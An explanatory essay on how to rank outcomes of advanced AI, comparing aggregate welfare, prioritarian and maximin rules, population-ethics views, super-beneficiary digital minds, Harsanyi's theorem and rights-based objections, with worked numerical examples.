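# What makes an outcome of advanced AI good: choosing between aggregate welfare, rights, distribution and the worst-off

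## What a criterion for outcomes is, and why every assessment of AI contains one

A criterion for outcomes is a rule that ranks ways the world could turn out as better or worse. Moral philosophers and welfare economists have proposed many such rules, most of them without artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. The rules matter to the study of AI because advanced systems, meaning those that could do most of the work people now do, might change how much a society produces, who owns what it produces, who holds power and which people come to exist. Anyone who calls such a change good or bad has used a rule to rank it against some alternative.

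An *outcome* is a whole way things could turn out, including who exists, how their lives go and how others treat them. The *assessor* is whoever makes the assessment, such as a modeller, a laboratory, a legislature or a person filling in a survey, and so picks the *criterion*. *Welfare* means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. This definition leaves open whether a life goes well because of pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or goods such as health and friendship.

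### From forecast to verdict

Suppose a forecaster knew exactly what a new AI system would do to a national economy. Output would rise by a fifth, one clerical job in ten would disappear permanently, and the owners of data centres would become far richer. The forecast would not settle whether the country should want the system. Someone who cares about total income and someone who cares about the clerks could accept every number and still disagree, and better data would not resolve their disagreement.

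The economist Kasy (2024) argues in *The Political Economy of AI* that an AI system maximises a single measurable objective, while the many people in the society around it have conflicting objectives, so the system's actions almost always leave winners and losers. To judge the outcome as a whole, somebody has to weigh the gains against the losses. Forecasts from game theory don't show how to do this. The open course text *Ethical Frameworks for Strategic AI* gives the example of an autonomous system that must divide bandwidth or medical supplies among several claimants. Analysing the claimants' strategies can predict the stable patterns of behaviour they might settle into, but it gives no reason to think any of those patterns desirable.

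An assessment that counts only money still trades people off against each other. Kasy points out that some models in law and economics sum euros across people with equal weight, so an extra euro for a billionaire counts as much as an extra euro for someone who is starving. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, reach the same rule from total welfare, which is maximised by maximising total consumption if each person's welfare rises linearly with consumption. Few people believe that welfare works this way, but anyone who treats a projected rise in national income as a complete verdict on AI must assume either that it does or that distribution does not matter.

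### Four choices inside a criterion

Any criterion for outcomes determines four things: whose interests count, what to measure, how to combine the measurements across people, and what must not be sacrificed for any gain elsewhere.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) calls the question of whose interests count "standing". He mainly discusses AI that learns its ethics from society's views, but he argues that designers who build in their own ethical view face similar questions. In his example of a self-driving car, the occupants benefit from faster travel, while nearly everyone else benefits from slower travel because it uses less energy. One study he cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed the car. If the car learns its driving values only from its occupants, nobody else has standing. The same question arises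 for animals on automated farms and for AI systems themselves, which people could copy in such numbers that the systems' interests would outweigh those of all humans.

The question of whose interests count is largest for future people, who could vastly outnumber the living. On a *person-affecting view*, only the interests of people who already exist, or who will exist whatever anyone chooses, count. On an *impersonal view*, the interests of people who will exist only if someone makes a certain choice count too. If AI made it possible for a far larger population to live good lives, only an assessor with an impersonal view could count those additional lives as a benefit.

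An assessor must also choose what to measure. Kasy lists candidates from narrowest to broadest: the legal rights people formally hold; resources such as education, income and health; the options effectively open to them; and what they actually achieve, judged by a common standard or by their own preferences. The philosopher John Rawls proposed measuring "primary goods", which include civil and political rights, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. The economist Amartya Sen proposed measuring "capabilities", or what a person is really able to do and be. An assessor might also measure power, since Kasy argues that whoever controls data and computing infrastructure determines which objectives AI systems pursue.

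Even after a quantity is chosen, the method of measuring it can change the answer. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh future gains and losses against present ones. The discount rates in those studies ranged from −6%, at which the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, at which it counts for nothing. Some of the spread came from differences in what people were valuing, such as money or health, but much of it appeared to come from the procedures used to measure the rates.

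A *social welfare function* is a formula that combines everyone's welfare levels into a single ranking of outcomes. Kasy writes it as F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where V₁ to Vₙ are the welfare levels of n people. A small change in policy changes F by the sum of people's gains and losses, each multiplied by that person's weight. The ratio between two people's weights shows how much a gain for one counts against an equal gain for the other. An economist can also start from the policies a society has adopted and ask which weights would justify them. Kasy suggests reading those weights as a measure of whose interests prevail.

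Some actions may be impermissible even when they would produce a better total result. A rule against such an action is called a *side constraint*, and one example is a ban on punishing an innocent person to calm a riot. Side constraints are hard to fit into a formula. Baum imagines one person who believes that nobody may ever pollute heavily and another who believes that nobody may ever restrict how people drive. A machine that tried to measure the strength of these convictions could get two infinite values with opposite signs. Capping the values would make it possible to add them, but it would misrepresent what both people believe. An assessor who adopts side constraints therefore still needs to explain what happens when they conflict.

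### Three formulas and four futures

Three social welfare functions show how much the ranking of outcomes depends on the way people's welfare is combined. *Aggregate welfare* ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare. *Maximin* ranks them by the welfare of the worst-off. The *Nash product*, named after the mathematician John Nash, ranks them by the product of welfare levels and makes sense only when every level is above zero.

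- Sum: W = V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ
- Minimum: W = min(V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ)
- Nash product: W = V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ

A hypothetical country has three groups of equal size, and everyone within a group has the same welfare. In future A, the owners of AI systems might keep nearly all of the gain, while futures B and C spread a smaller total more evenly.

| Future | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Nash product | Minimum |
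|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 3 | **123** | 6,000 | 3 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 12 | 82 | **14,400** | 12 |
| C | 20 | 18 | 16 | 54 | 5,760 | **16** |

Each formula ranks a different future first, even though all three use the same facts about A, B and C. The sum is highest for A because group 1's welfare of 100 outweighs any differences in the other groups' welfare. The product is highest for B because it responds to proportional changes. Moving from A to B multiplies group 3's welfare by four and group 2's by one and a half, which more than makes up for cutting group 1's to two fifths. The minimum depends only on group 3, so it is highest for C, where group 3 does best.

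The ranking by sum depends on the groups being equal in size. If group 3 had ten times as many members as each of the others, a sum over people would put C first (198, against 190 for B and 150 for A), while the minimum for each outcome would stay the same.

The *priority view* holds that a gain in welfare counts for more the worse off its recipient is. How much more is a further choice. One family of formulas sets it with a single parameter and ranges from the plain sum towards the minimum. Maximin cannot separate two outcomes whose worst-off members are equally badly off. *Leximin* breaks the tie by comparing the next worst-off, then the next, and so on. For example, C and a future at 50, 17 and 16 both have a minimum of 16. Leximin ranks C higher because its middle group has 18 instead of 17, even though group 1 has only 20 in C and would have 50 in the other future.

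All of these rules are forms of what Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, called welfarism, the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the welfare in it. The sum of welfare is one welfarist rule and the minimum is another. Sen cautioned against attributing the second rule to Rawls, as people often do, because Rawls judged the position of the worst-off by primary goods rather than welfare. A Rawlsian therefore need not accept a ranking of A, B and C based on these figures.

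A fourth future, D, has welfare of 60, 40 and 30. Its sum is 130, its product 72,000 and its minimum 30, so it comes first on all three measures. Every group has more in D than in B or C, and only group 1 would have been better off in A. But one group loses its political rights in D. If the figures already include whatever distress and insecurity this loss causes, a welfarist has no ground for objecting to D. An assessor with a rights criterion excludes D anyway, but needs another criterion to rank A, B and C, because the rights criterion does not distinguish between them on the facts given.

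That refusal can leave everyone with less welfare than they could have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives a 1970 proof by Sen that shows a similar conflict. Two people, Lewd and Prude, must settle who reads a controversial novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would sooner read it himself than have nobody read it. If each may decide whether he himself reads, Lewd reading ranks above nobody reading, and nobody reading ranks above Prude reading. Yet both prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading, so the ranking is circular. Sen's theorem is that no rule that accepts every possible combination of preferences can avoid such circles while respecting both unanimous preferences and even a small private sphere for two people. Several critics reply that his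 private-sphere condition is a poor model of a right. Voting is not a private matter like reading a novel, but D forces the same kind of choice between protecting a right and benefiting everyone.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Comparing groups in the table requires assuming that 16 for one group and 18 for another are on the same scale. An *interpersonal comparison* is a judgement that one person's welfare, or gain in welfare, is larger than another's, and different formulas need different kinds. To say that A has a larger sum than C, an assessor must hold that group 1's gain of 80 and group 2's gain of 2 together exceed group 3's loss of 13, which is a comparison of gains, or "units". To say that C has the better minimum, the assessor needs to know only that group 3 in A is worse off than anyone in C, which is a comparison of "levels". The economist Kenneth Arrow rejected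 both kinds, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But without such comparisons, and with three or more options, no social ranking can satisfy a short list of mild conditions, among them that unanimous preferences prevail and that no single person dictates the result. Allowing comparisons of either levels or units removes the impossibility. How believable the comparisons are depends on the account of welfare. Pleasure is hard to compare, since each person feels only his or her own. The satisfaction of desires may be easier to compare, but it is questionable whether it is fair to count someone content with cheap food as doing no worse than someone whom only caviar will satisfy. Comparing resources or primary goods avoids much of this trouble, but it measures what people have to live on rather than how their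 lives go.

### A criterion inside an AI experiment

Researchers who build and test AI systems make these choices too, usually when they define a score. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which six language-model agents, split into two teams, gathered resources on a small grid for shared projects. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminated the agent that had contributed least. The researchers searched for the written rules of conduct under which the group did best. They defined "best" by a Societal Stability Score, calculated as 0.5 times productivity, plus 0.3 times the survival rate, minus 0.2 times the frequency of conflict, with a minimum of zero. Rules telling the agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, while the rules the search produced scored 0.556.

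Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that any such formula requires value judgements, and they describe theirs as a blend of utilitarian concern for total output and Rawlsian concern for the worst-off. The improvement they report reflects only the utilitarian concern. A third of the agents survived under both sets of rules, and neither set produced any conflict, so the whole improvement came from productivity, which rose from 30% to 91%. The survival rate is also an average, not a measure of how the worst-off agent fares. The Overseer removes four of the six agents in a full run, so the worst-off agent is always an eliminated one, and a true minimum of survival would have scored both sets of rules the same. The ranking is fairly secure, since any positive weight on productivity puts the evolved rules ahead. The size of the improvement is less secure, since swapping the weights on productivity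 and survival reduces it from 123% to roughly 70%.

### Whose principles an AI system should serve

An AI system that acts on an objective ranks outcomes whenever it acts, so its designers face the same four choices as anyone judging the results. Researchers use *alignment* to mean getting a system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. Korinek and Balwit object that much of the literature leaves unclear which people are meant. They call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on third parties, and socially aligned if it pursues society's goals, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects.

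They illustrate the difference with a recommendation model that maximises engagement on a social network and increases political polarisation. The type of failure depends on what the operator wants, even though the software and its effects are the same. If the operator finds out and carries on, the model is doing what he wants, and the failure is in social alignment. If he is dismayed because the goal he set was narrower than what he cared about, direct alignment has failed as well.

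Serving society requires a social ranking of outcomes. Korinek and Balwit use social welfare functions to describe an ideal ranking, but concede that no general method turns many people's preferences into a complete and consistent one. They settle for a partial ranking, made up of the comparisons on which people broadly agree, and treat human rights as a common way of recording such agreement. This is sensible, but futures A to D show how few comparisons a partial ranking may include. If each group considers only its own welfare, the three groups agree only that D is better than B and that D is better than C, and a right to political participation overturns both comparisons.

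In a 2020 paper that Korinek and Balwit cite, the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished AI that follows a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values, and found each of the first five insufficient on its own. Even a system that perfectly served everyone's interests would need a principle for cases where those interests conflict, and a way to decide whether animals and people not yet born count. Gabriel argued that people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, so building a single moral doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on those who reject it. He saw the task as finding principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than identifying the one true moral theory.

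Gabriel examined three ways of finding them. One is to look for principles that different moral traditions already share, with human rights as the leading candidate. Another is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own position or beliefs, which he thought, tentatively, might favour principles that give priority to the least well-off. The last is to combine people's actual views, by voting or some other procedure. These methods may produce different criteria, so a designer who wants to be fair still has to choose a method. Gabriel also doubted that engineers could solve the technical problem first and add whatever values they liked afterwards. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, has much the same structure as utilitarianism, and he expected rights to be harder to specify and guarantee in such a system.

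Designers can't leave the whole choice of criterion to the AI system either. A system that learns society's values must start with instructions about whose values to learn, how to detect them and how to combine them, and Baum argues that the learning process cannot supply those instructions itself. He compares this to women's suffrage in the United States, where men had to decide to extend the vote to women because women could not vote on their own inclusion.

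## The case for aggregate welfare

Aggregate welfare is the simplest to state of the criteria a designer or a legislature might choose: it ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. Because the sum gives every person's welfare the same weight, a larger gain to one person outweighs a smaller loss to another, whoever the two people are. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that textbook utilitarianism adds to this rule the claims that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, and that people ought always to bring about the best outcome. An assessor can use the rule without accepting either claim.

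Defenders of aggregate welfare start from impartiality. Suppose a health service can afford to run a diagnostic AI system in only one of two hospitals, each with 1,000 patients. The system would give each patient one extra year of healthy life in the northern hospital and three in the southern, so the total benefit is greater in the southern hospital. To prefer the northern one, someone would have to believe that a year of life matters more than three times as much when a northern patient gets it, and defenders see no reason to believe that.

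Counting everyone's welfare equally can also favour the poor. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare. On that assumption, an extra $1,000 a year adds about 70 times as much welfare for someone living on $1,000 as for someone living on $100,000. An assessor who ranks outcomes by total welfare can therefore favour spreading the income from AI widely, even if she places no value on equality for its own sake. She can also easily account for risk by weighting the total in each possible outcome by its probability. Charles Jones and Nick Bostrom, for example, have built models that weigh a chance of catastrophe from AI against the expected gains in welfare.

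None of this explains why an assessor should add welfare levels instead of combining them in some other way. Greaves finds no argument for adding in Jeremy Bentham, who just told his readers to do it, and John Stuart Mill was barely explicit that he was adding. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. By the mid-twentieth century, many economists had given up on adding welfare because they doubted that anyone could measure it and compare it between people. Abram Bergson proposed a general social welfare function instead, whose form each assessor would choose according to their own values. John Harsanyi described this situation at the start of *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His own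 theorem shows that anyone who accepts a few conditions on rational choice under risk has to choose a weighted sum.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem concerns a fixed group of people and a list of possible outcomes. A *lottery* gives each outcome a probability. For every person there is a ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person, and there is one further ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall. Harsanyi treated these rankings as preferences, while Greaves treats them directly as rankings of better and worse. The theorem has three conditions:

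- Each individual ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the Pareto condition.

The axioms of expected utility theory require that any two lotteries can be compared. If A is better than B and B is better than C, they also require that A is better than C and that some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Another axiom, *independence*, requires that the ranking of two lotteries stays the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an assessor can represent any ranking that satisfies these axioms by giving each outcome a number, its *utility*, and ranking lotteries by their probability-weighted average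 utility. If a person's worst outcome has utility 0 and their best has utility 1, an outcome exactly as good for them as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst has utility 0.7.

The proof can be sketched in four steps:

1. By the first two conditions, each person's ranking has a utility function (u₁ to uₙ), and the overall ranking has one too (W).
2. If two lotteries give everyone the same expected utility, each is at least as good as the other for everyone. The Pareto condition then makes them equally good overall, so W depends only on the list of individual utilities.
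3. Mixing two lotteries half and half puts every person's expected utility halfway between its two old values, and it does the same to W. The same holds for every other mixture. Only a linear function behaves like this, so W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.
4. Because a gain for one person with no loss to anyone else must be an improvement, every weight from a₁ to aₙ is positive.

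An example shows how other formulas break the conditions. Suppose a government is choosing between two AI policies for two regions of equal size. Under the risky policy, a coin flip decides which region gets a new industry and ends up with a utility of 100, while the other ends up with 0. Under the cautious policy, both end up with 49. The risky policy is better for both regions, because it gives each an expected utility of 50. But an assessor who adds up the square roots of the utilities scores the risky policy at 10, however the coin lands, and the cautious policy at 14. She therefore ranks the cautious policy higher, although it is worse for both regions. An assessor who looks only at the lowest utility does the same, since she compares 0 with 49.

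Some people would still choose the cautious policy because they know the risky one will leave one region with nothing, even though nobody knows which. Greaves accepts that anyone who values equality of welfare in itself has a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for lotteries. She also reports an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that we should defer to people's own tastes but not to their factual beliefs. For example, the owners and employees of a firm might both welcome automation because each side expects to win the later dispute over the profits. At least one side is wrong, so their agreement is poor evidence that automation is the better choice. The theorem avoids this problem by using the same probabilities for everybody, but forecasts about advanced AI rarely offer probabilities that everybody accepts.

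### Equal weights and the measurement of welfare

Even if all three conditions hold, the theorem yields only a weighted sum of utilities. That sum is aggregate welfare only if the weights are equal and the utilities measure welfare.

The weights are a problem because the scale of each utility function is arbitrary. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten does not change how that person ranks lotteries, and dividing the person's weight by ten then keeps the overall ranking the same. An assessor can always choose scales that make every weight equal to one, but this only changes the notation. To show that people count equally, she needs a separate basis for comparing their utilities. In another argument, Harsanyi gives everyone equal weight by imagining an observer with an equal chance of being each person. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends interpersonal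 comparisons using the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If each such increase counts the same for everyone, it provides a common unit.

Digital minds, meaning AI systems with experiences or interests of their own, would make it much harder to find a common unit of welfare. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each individual's welfare should get. They consider methods that give every agent an equal say, based only on the structure of its preferences. A digital thermostat might then get as much weight as a psychologically complex mind. These methods also ignore emotion and the other signs people ordinarily use to judge how strongly someone wants something. Setting the weights by bargaining power would avoid giving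 a thermostat the same weight as a person, but they think this comes dangerously close to "might makes right".

Sen and the economist John Weymark object to the other assumption, that utilities measure welfare. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive utilities from a ranking of gambles. Suppose a person's worst, middle and best lives contain 0, 49 and 100 units of welfare. If the middle life is as good for her as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, its utility is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. Utility here is ten times the square root of welfare. If the same holds for everyone, an assessor who adds up utilities is in effect adding up square roots of welfare, which is a form of the priority view. Harsanyi's conditions would then support that view instead of the criterion he meant to defend. Greaves reports that most people who have written on the question side with Sen and Weymark.

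Greaves defends Harsanyi against this objection and regards the dispute as a minor one about the meaning of a word. The objection depends on "welfare" already having named a definite quantity, which utility might not match. She tentatively argues that before the 1940s the word had no single precise meaning and fit several ways of putting numbers on a ranking of better and worse lives. If so, Harsanyi made a vague idea precise, rather than confusing two quantities, and then showed that utilitarianism in that precise sense follows from his conditions.

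Her reply removes the charge of confusion, but it also makes the conclusion more modest. If welfare is utility, then calling one gain twice as large as another is a statement about which gambles are good for a person. Someone who measures welfare by noticeable steps of happiness can still ask whether the two scales agree, and the theorem does not guarantee that they do.

### Diamond's coin flip

The economist Peter Diamond criticized a different part of the argument in 1967. In a version of his example, a hospital's allocation program has one dose of a drug for two patients, Ann and Ben, who would benefit equally. The program can give the dose to Ann or flip a fair coin.

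| Choice | Heads | Tails | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the dose to Ann | Ann 1, Ben 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0 | 1 |
| Flip a coin | Ann 1, Ben 0 | Ann 0, Ben 1 | 1 |

The sum is 1 whatever happens, so ranking by the sum makes giving Ann the dose and flipping a coin for it equally good. If flipping the coin reduced the sum even slightly, it would rank lower. Many people think the coin flip is better because it gives Ben a chance. Diamond agreed and traced the problem to the independence axiom. Ann's getting the dose and Ben's getting it are equally good overall, so independence implies that giving it to Ben instead of Ann on tails makes the choice no better or worse. Diamond accepted the axiom for an individual's choices about their own life but rejected it for the overall ranking.

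Harsanyi answered that people who decide for others should meet at least as high a standard of rationality as people who decide for themselves. On his view, a lottery is valuable for its effects. For example, it can stop officials from favouring their friends, and the sum of welfare already includes such effects.

But the intuition about Ann and Ben remains when those effects are absent. An assessor can keep the independence axiom by treating "Ann gets the dose after a fair flip" and "Ann gets the dose because the program picked her" as different outcomes. This is reasonable if an outcome includes how people are treated. But if Ben never learns how the program decided, his welfare is the same in both outcomes. The assessor is then valuing fairness separately from welfare, and so no longer ranks outcomes by total welfare alone.

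### Total and average welfare

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the same people exist in every outcome. Total welfare and average welfare then rank outcomes the same way, because the average is the total divided by a constant. The rankings can differ when a choice affects how many people will exist. Advanced AI could make such choices routine, since anyone with enough hardware can copy software.

Philosophers have proposed several criteria for these cases. The *total view* ranks populations by the sum of welfare, and the *average view* ranks them by welfare per person. A *critical-level view* subtracts a fixed positive amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare and ranks populations by the sum of the results. The table uses a critical level of 20.

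| Future | People (billions) | Welfare of each | Total (billions) | Average | Sum above critical level (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 80 | 800 | **80** | **600** |
| Large | 100 | 25 | **2,500** | 25 | 500 |

The total view has a well-known drawback, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. It ranks a future of a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living above the small future, because a welfare of 1 each adds up to 1,000 billion.

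The average view avoids this but has another problem, which Parfit found and Hong (2024) retells in *Group prioritarianism*. If the ancient Egyptians were happier than anyone since, every later life lowers the average of all lives ever lived, however good that life is. Whether people today should have children would then depend on research into ancient Egypt. On the average view, adding people with a welfare of −40 to a world where everyone is at −50 is also an improvement.

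Critical-level views count a good life as making the world worse if its welfare falls below a set level. In *Better Futures* (2025, written partly with Fin Moorhouse), MacAskill applies this to digital minds that someone starts for a single task and then shuts down. Each might be happy throughout and still fall below the critical level. If the level is 20, a mind with a lifetime welfare of 5 subtracts 15, and a future full of such minds could be worse than an empty one. The total view counts each of them as a gain. No known view avoids all of these difficulties, and Hong cites a proof by Gustaf Arrhenius that several plausible principles about population cannot all be true.

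### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more welfare from any sacrifice people make for it than they lose. He objected that utilitarianism "seems to require that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Parfit replied that a life millions of times better than the best human life is hard to imagine, but that very large populations are easy to imagine and raise the same problem.

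Shulman and Bostrom argue that AI could make the monster real. They drop Nozick's word as offensive and define a *super-beneficiary* as a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". They describe nine ways in which digital minds might become super-beneficiaries, several of which depend on a particular account of welfare:

- Digital minds could be cheap to copy and to run. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten minds for a year, the same energy would buy 120 times as much life.
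- Computer hardware switches millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so a mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.
- Designers could give digital minds more intense pleasures. Evolution may have made the worst human pains stronger than the best pleasures because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within moments, in a fire for example, but cannot gain as much from a single meal.
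- If welfare is the satisfaction of desires, a mind could have desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as wanting at least fourteen stars to exist.
- If welfare includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds might exceed humans in those too.

Shulman and Bostrom's other paths concern the balance of pleasure over pain, the strength of desires and the size of a mind. They think at least one path will probably prove feasible because the paths are so varied. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that they conflate two ideas. Their definition concerns how efficiently one individual turns resources into its own welfare, but their first path, rapid copying, concerns the number of individuals. The distinction matters to anyone who would let the needs of a million ordinary minds outweigh those of one person but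 would not sacrifice that person to a single ecstatic being. It does not affect total welfare, which is the same whether a million units belong to one mind or to a million.

Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple utilitarian view, once super-beneficiaries exist, humans should hand over all their resources and perish if they are no longer useful. The total view also gives a strong reason to create such beings. Shulman and Bostrom argue that other moral views face a milder version of the problem. If a state pays everyone an equal basic income and digital minds multiply quickly, the payment eventually falls below what a human needs to live. Equal votes would put a digital majority in control of taxes and property. To avoid this, a society would have to favour humans over minds of equal moral status, or restrict how fast digital minds reproduce.

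Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich that even a tiny share would be enormous. Their later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), lists possible minimum shares for humanity, each with a weaker case than the one before. The first is a fantastically good life for everybody. The next is one quadrillionth of all accessible resources per person, or 0.0008% of the total for eight billion people. The most generous is perhaps 10% for humanity as a whole.

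None of these shares maximizes aggregate welfare, since the total is still highest when humans get nothing. Shulman and Bostrom defend the compromise as a hedge against moral error and a way to respect different moral views and avoid conflict. Someone who is certain that only total welfare matters would accept the compromise only to avoid a worse result.

### Hong's group prioritarianism

Hong claims in his abstract that the problem isn't limited to theories that add up welfare. If people ought to do whatever has the best consequences, he writes, every existing welfarist theory would give everything to super-beneficiaries. He assumes that the resources that support one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much welfare. His argument relies on a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, under which a population becomes better when ten such beings replace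 one happy human. Anyone who accepts the principle can apply it repeatedly until no humans are left, and because each replacement is an improvement, the final population is the best of all.

The total and average views both imply the principle. The priority view does too, although it gives less weight to gains for the well-off. If the priority formula adds up the square roots of each being's welfare, the human, with a welfare of 100, contributes 10. Ten beings with a welfare of 10,000 each contribute 100 apiece, or 1,000 together. The gain is still positive, though smaller than under the total view.

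Hong is more careful in the body of his paper than in the abstract. He allows that a strong person-affecting view conflicts with the principle, because the replacement makes nobody better off. On that view the two populations cannot be ranked, so the view gives no reason to call a world without humans worse. His survey of views omits maximin. If humans and super-beneficiaries already live side by side and the humans are worse off, maximin forbids starving the humans to make the others happier.

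To reach the verdict that losing humanity would be worse, Hong applies the priority view to groups instead of individuals. He first adds up welfare within each group. He then applies a function g that rises more and more slowly, and adds the results:

O = g(welfare of super-beneficiaries) + g(welfare of humans)

As the super-beneficiaries' total welfare grows, each further unit adds less to O, until giving resources to humans adds more. Suppose that super-beneficiaries turn resources into welfare 1,000 times as efficiently as humans do, and that g is the square root. If humans receive x% of resources, O is √(1000(100 − x)) + √x, which is highest when x is 100/1001, a human share of about 0.1%. At 10,000 times the efficiency, the best human share falls to about 0.01%, which matches Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. If g is the logarithm instead, the efficiency only adds a constant to O, so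 an equal split is best however efficient the super-beneficiaries are.

Humanity's share therefore depends heavily on the choice of g, and Hong does not argue for a particular one. It depends just as much on what counts as a group. The theory becomes the ordinary priority view if each individual is a separate group, and the total view if everyone belongs to one group. Hong suggests that the groups that matter are those that help explain large differences in welfare, but he also holds that nobody can identify them without already relying on judgements about which distributions are better. So an assessor who is unsure whether humans should keep a share can't use the theory to settle the question.

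The square-root formula also has trouble with new groups. Suppose a single group has a total welfare of 1,000, and someone splits it by mildly oppressing its bald members, leaving two groups with 499 and 500. O rises from 31.6 to 44.7, so the formula counts the oppression as an improvement. Hong avoids this by holding that populations containing different groups cannot be compared. His theory then no longer implies that the oppression makes things better, but it doesn't imply that it makes things worse either. The theory also can't settle whether people should create super-beneficiaries. It can compare futures only once super-beneficiaries exist, and it then ranks a future that keeps humans above one that loses them.

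Hong's view has some other strange results. Which of two equally happy people should get a chocolate bar can depend on how well their ancestors lived. In another case, a few royals live splendidly while a vast population has lives barely worth living. If the larger group's total welfare is high enough, creating one more royal with a merely acceptable life can be better than doubling the welfare of everyone in the larger group. Hong accepts these results in order to have a welfarist reason for keeping humanity. An assessor who thinks that humans have a right to survive, or that something besides welfare matters, can conclude that humanity should be kept without accepting these results.

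### Why the total view is hard to satisfy

On the total view, even a future that treats both humans and digital minds well might achieve almost none of the value that was possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse examine this possibility in one of the *Better Futures* essays, where they call a future "mostly great" if it has more than half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. They measure value by gambles, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, so a future is mostly great if getting it for certain is better than a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. They call a moral view "fussy" if very few likely futures are mostly great on that view, assuming that people try no harder than they do today to achieve the best outcome.

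MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like, with no war and very little suffering among animals or digital beings. On the total view, this future falls far short of the best possible one, partly because it is so small. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal civilisation that filled the whole Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the best ways of turning matter and energy into welfare to be far better than nearly all the others. A civilisation could therefore spread across the universe and still lose most of the possible value by running the wrong kinds of minds or acting on a mistaken account of welfare. For example, a universe of blissful machines would be nearly worthless if welfare requires friendship and discovery. Lives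 rich in both may waste resources that could have produced more bliss, if welfare is pleasant experience.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most upper limits on how much value there can be do not avoid this problem. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is such a small part of the total that its value still rises almost in proportion to its size. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how an assessor combines good and bad things. If she limits each separately and then adds them, one star system full of bad things among 10²² good ones can be enough to make a future fail the test. If she subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, the view is much easier to satisfy. But a tiny shift in the balance can then move a vast future from no better than extinction to nearly ideal, and such a view may favour extinction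 if the worst futures are bad enough.

The essay considers only views that can compare every pair of prospects, which MacAskill calls a substantial assumption. It therefore leaves out Hong's theory, under which some prospects cannot be compared. The common-sense utopia would still be a wonderful place to live on a fussy view, so such a view is not pessimistic in absolute terms. Fussiness does, however, change how a view ranks gambles. The total view ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guarantee of the common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that someone could accept this ranking and still think it wrong to take such a gamble with other people's lives.

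## The case for rights

Ranking outcomes by total welfare cannot account for the objection that it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives. A defender of rights can explain that such a gamble is wrong because some people would bear the loss without having agreed to the risk, while others would enjoy the gain.

Robert Nozick gave this argument its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the book that contains his utility monster. A person may reasonably endure an hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because the person who bears the pain also gets the benefit. Adding up welfare treats a whole society like that one patient. Nozick objected that a society consists of separate people and is not a further being that suffers now for its own later good, so a person sacrificed for the others gets nothing back.

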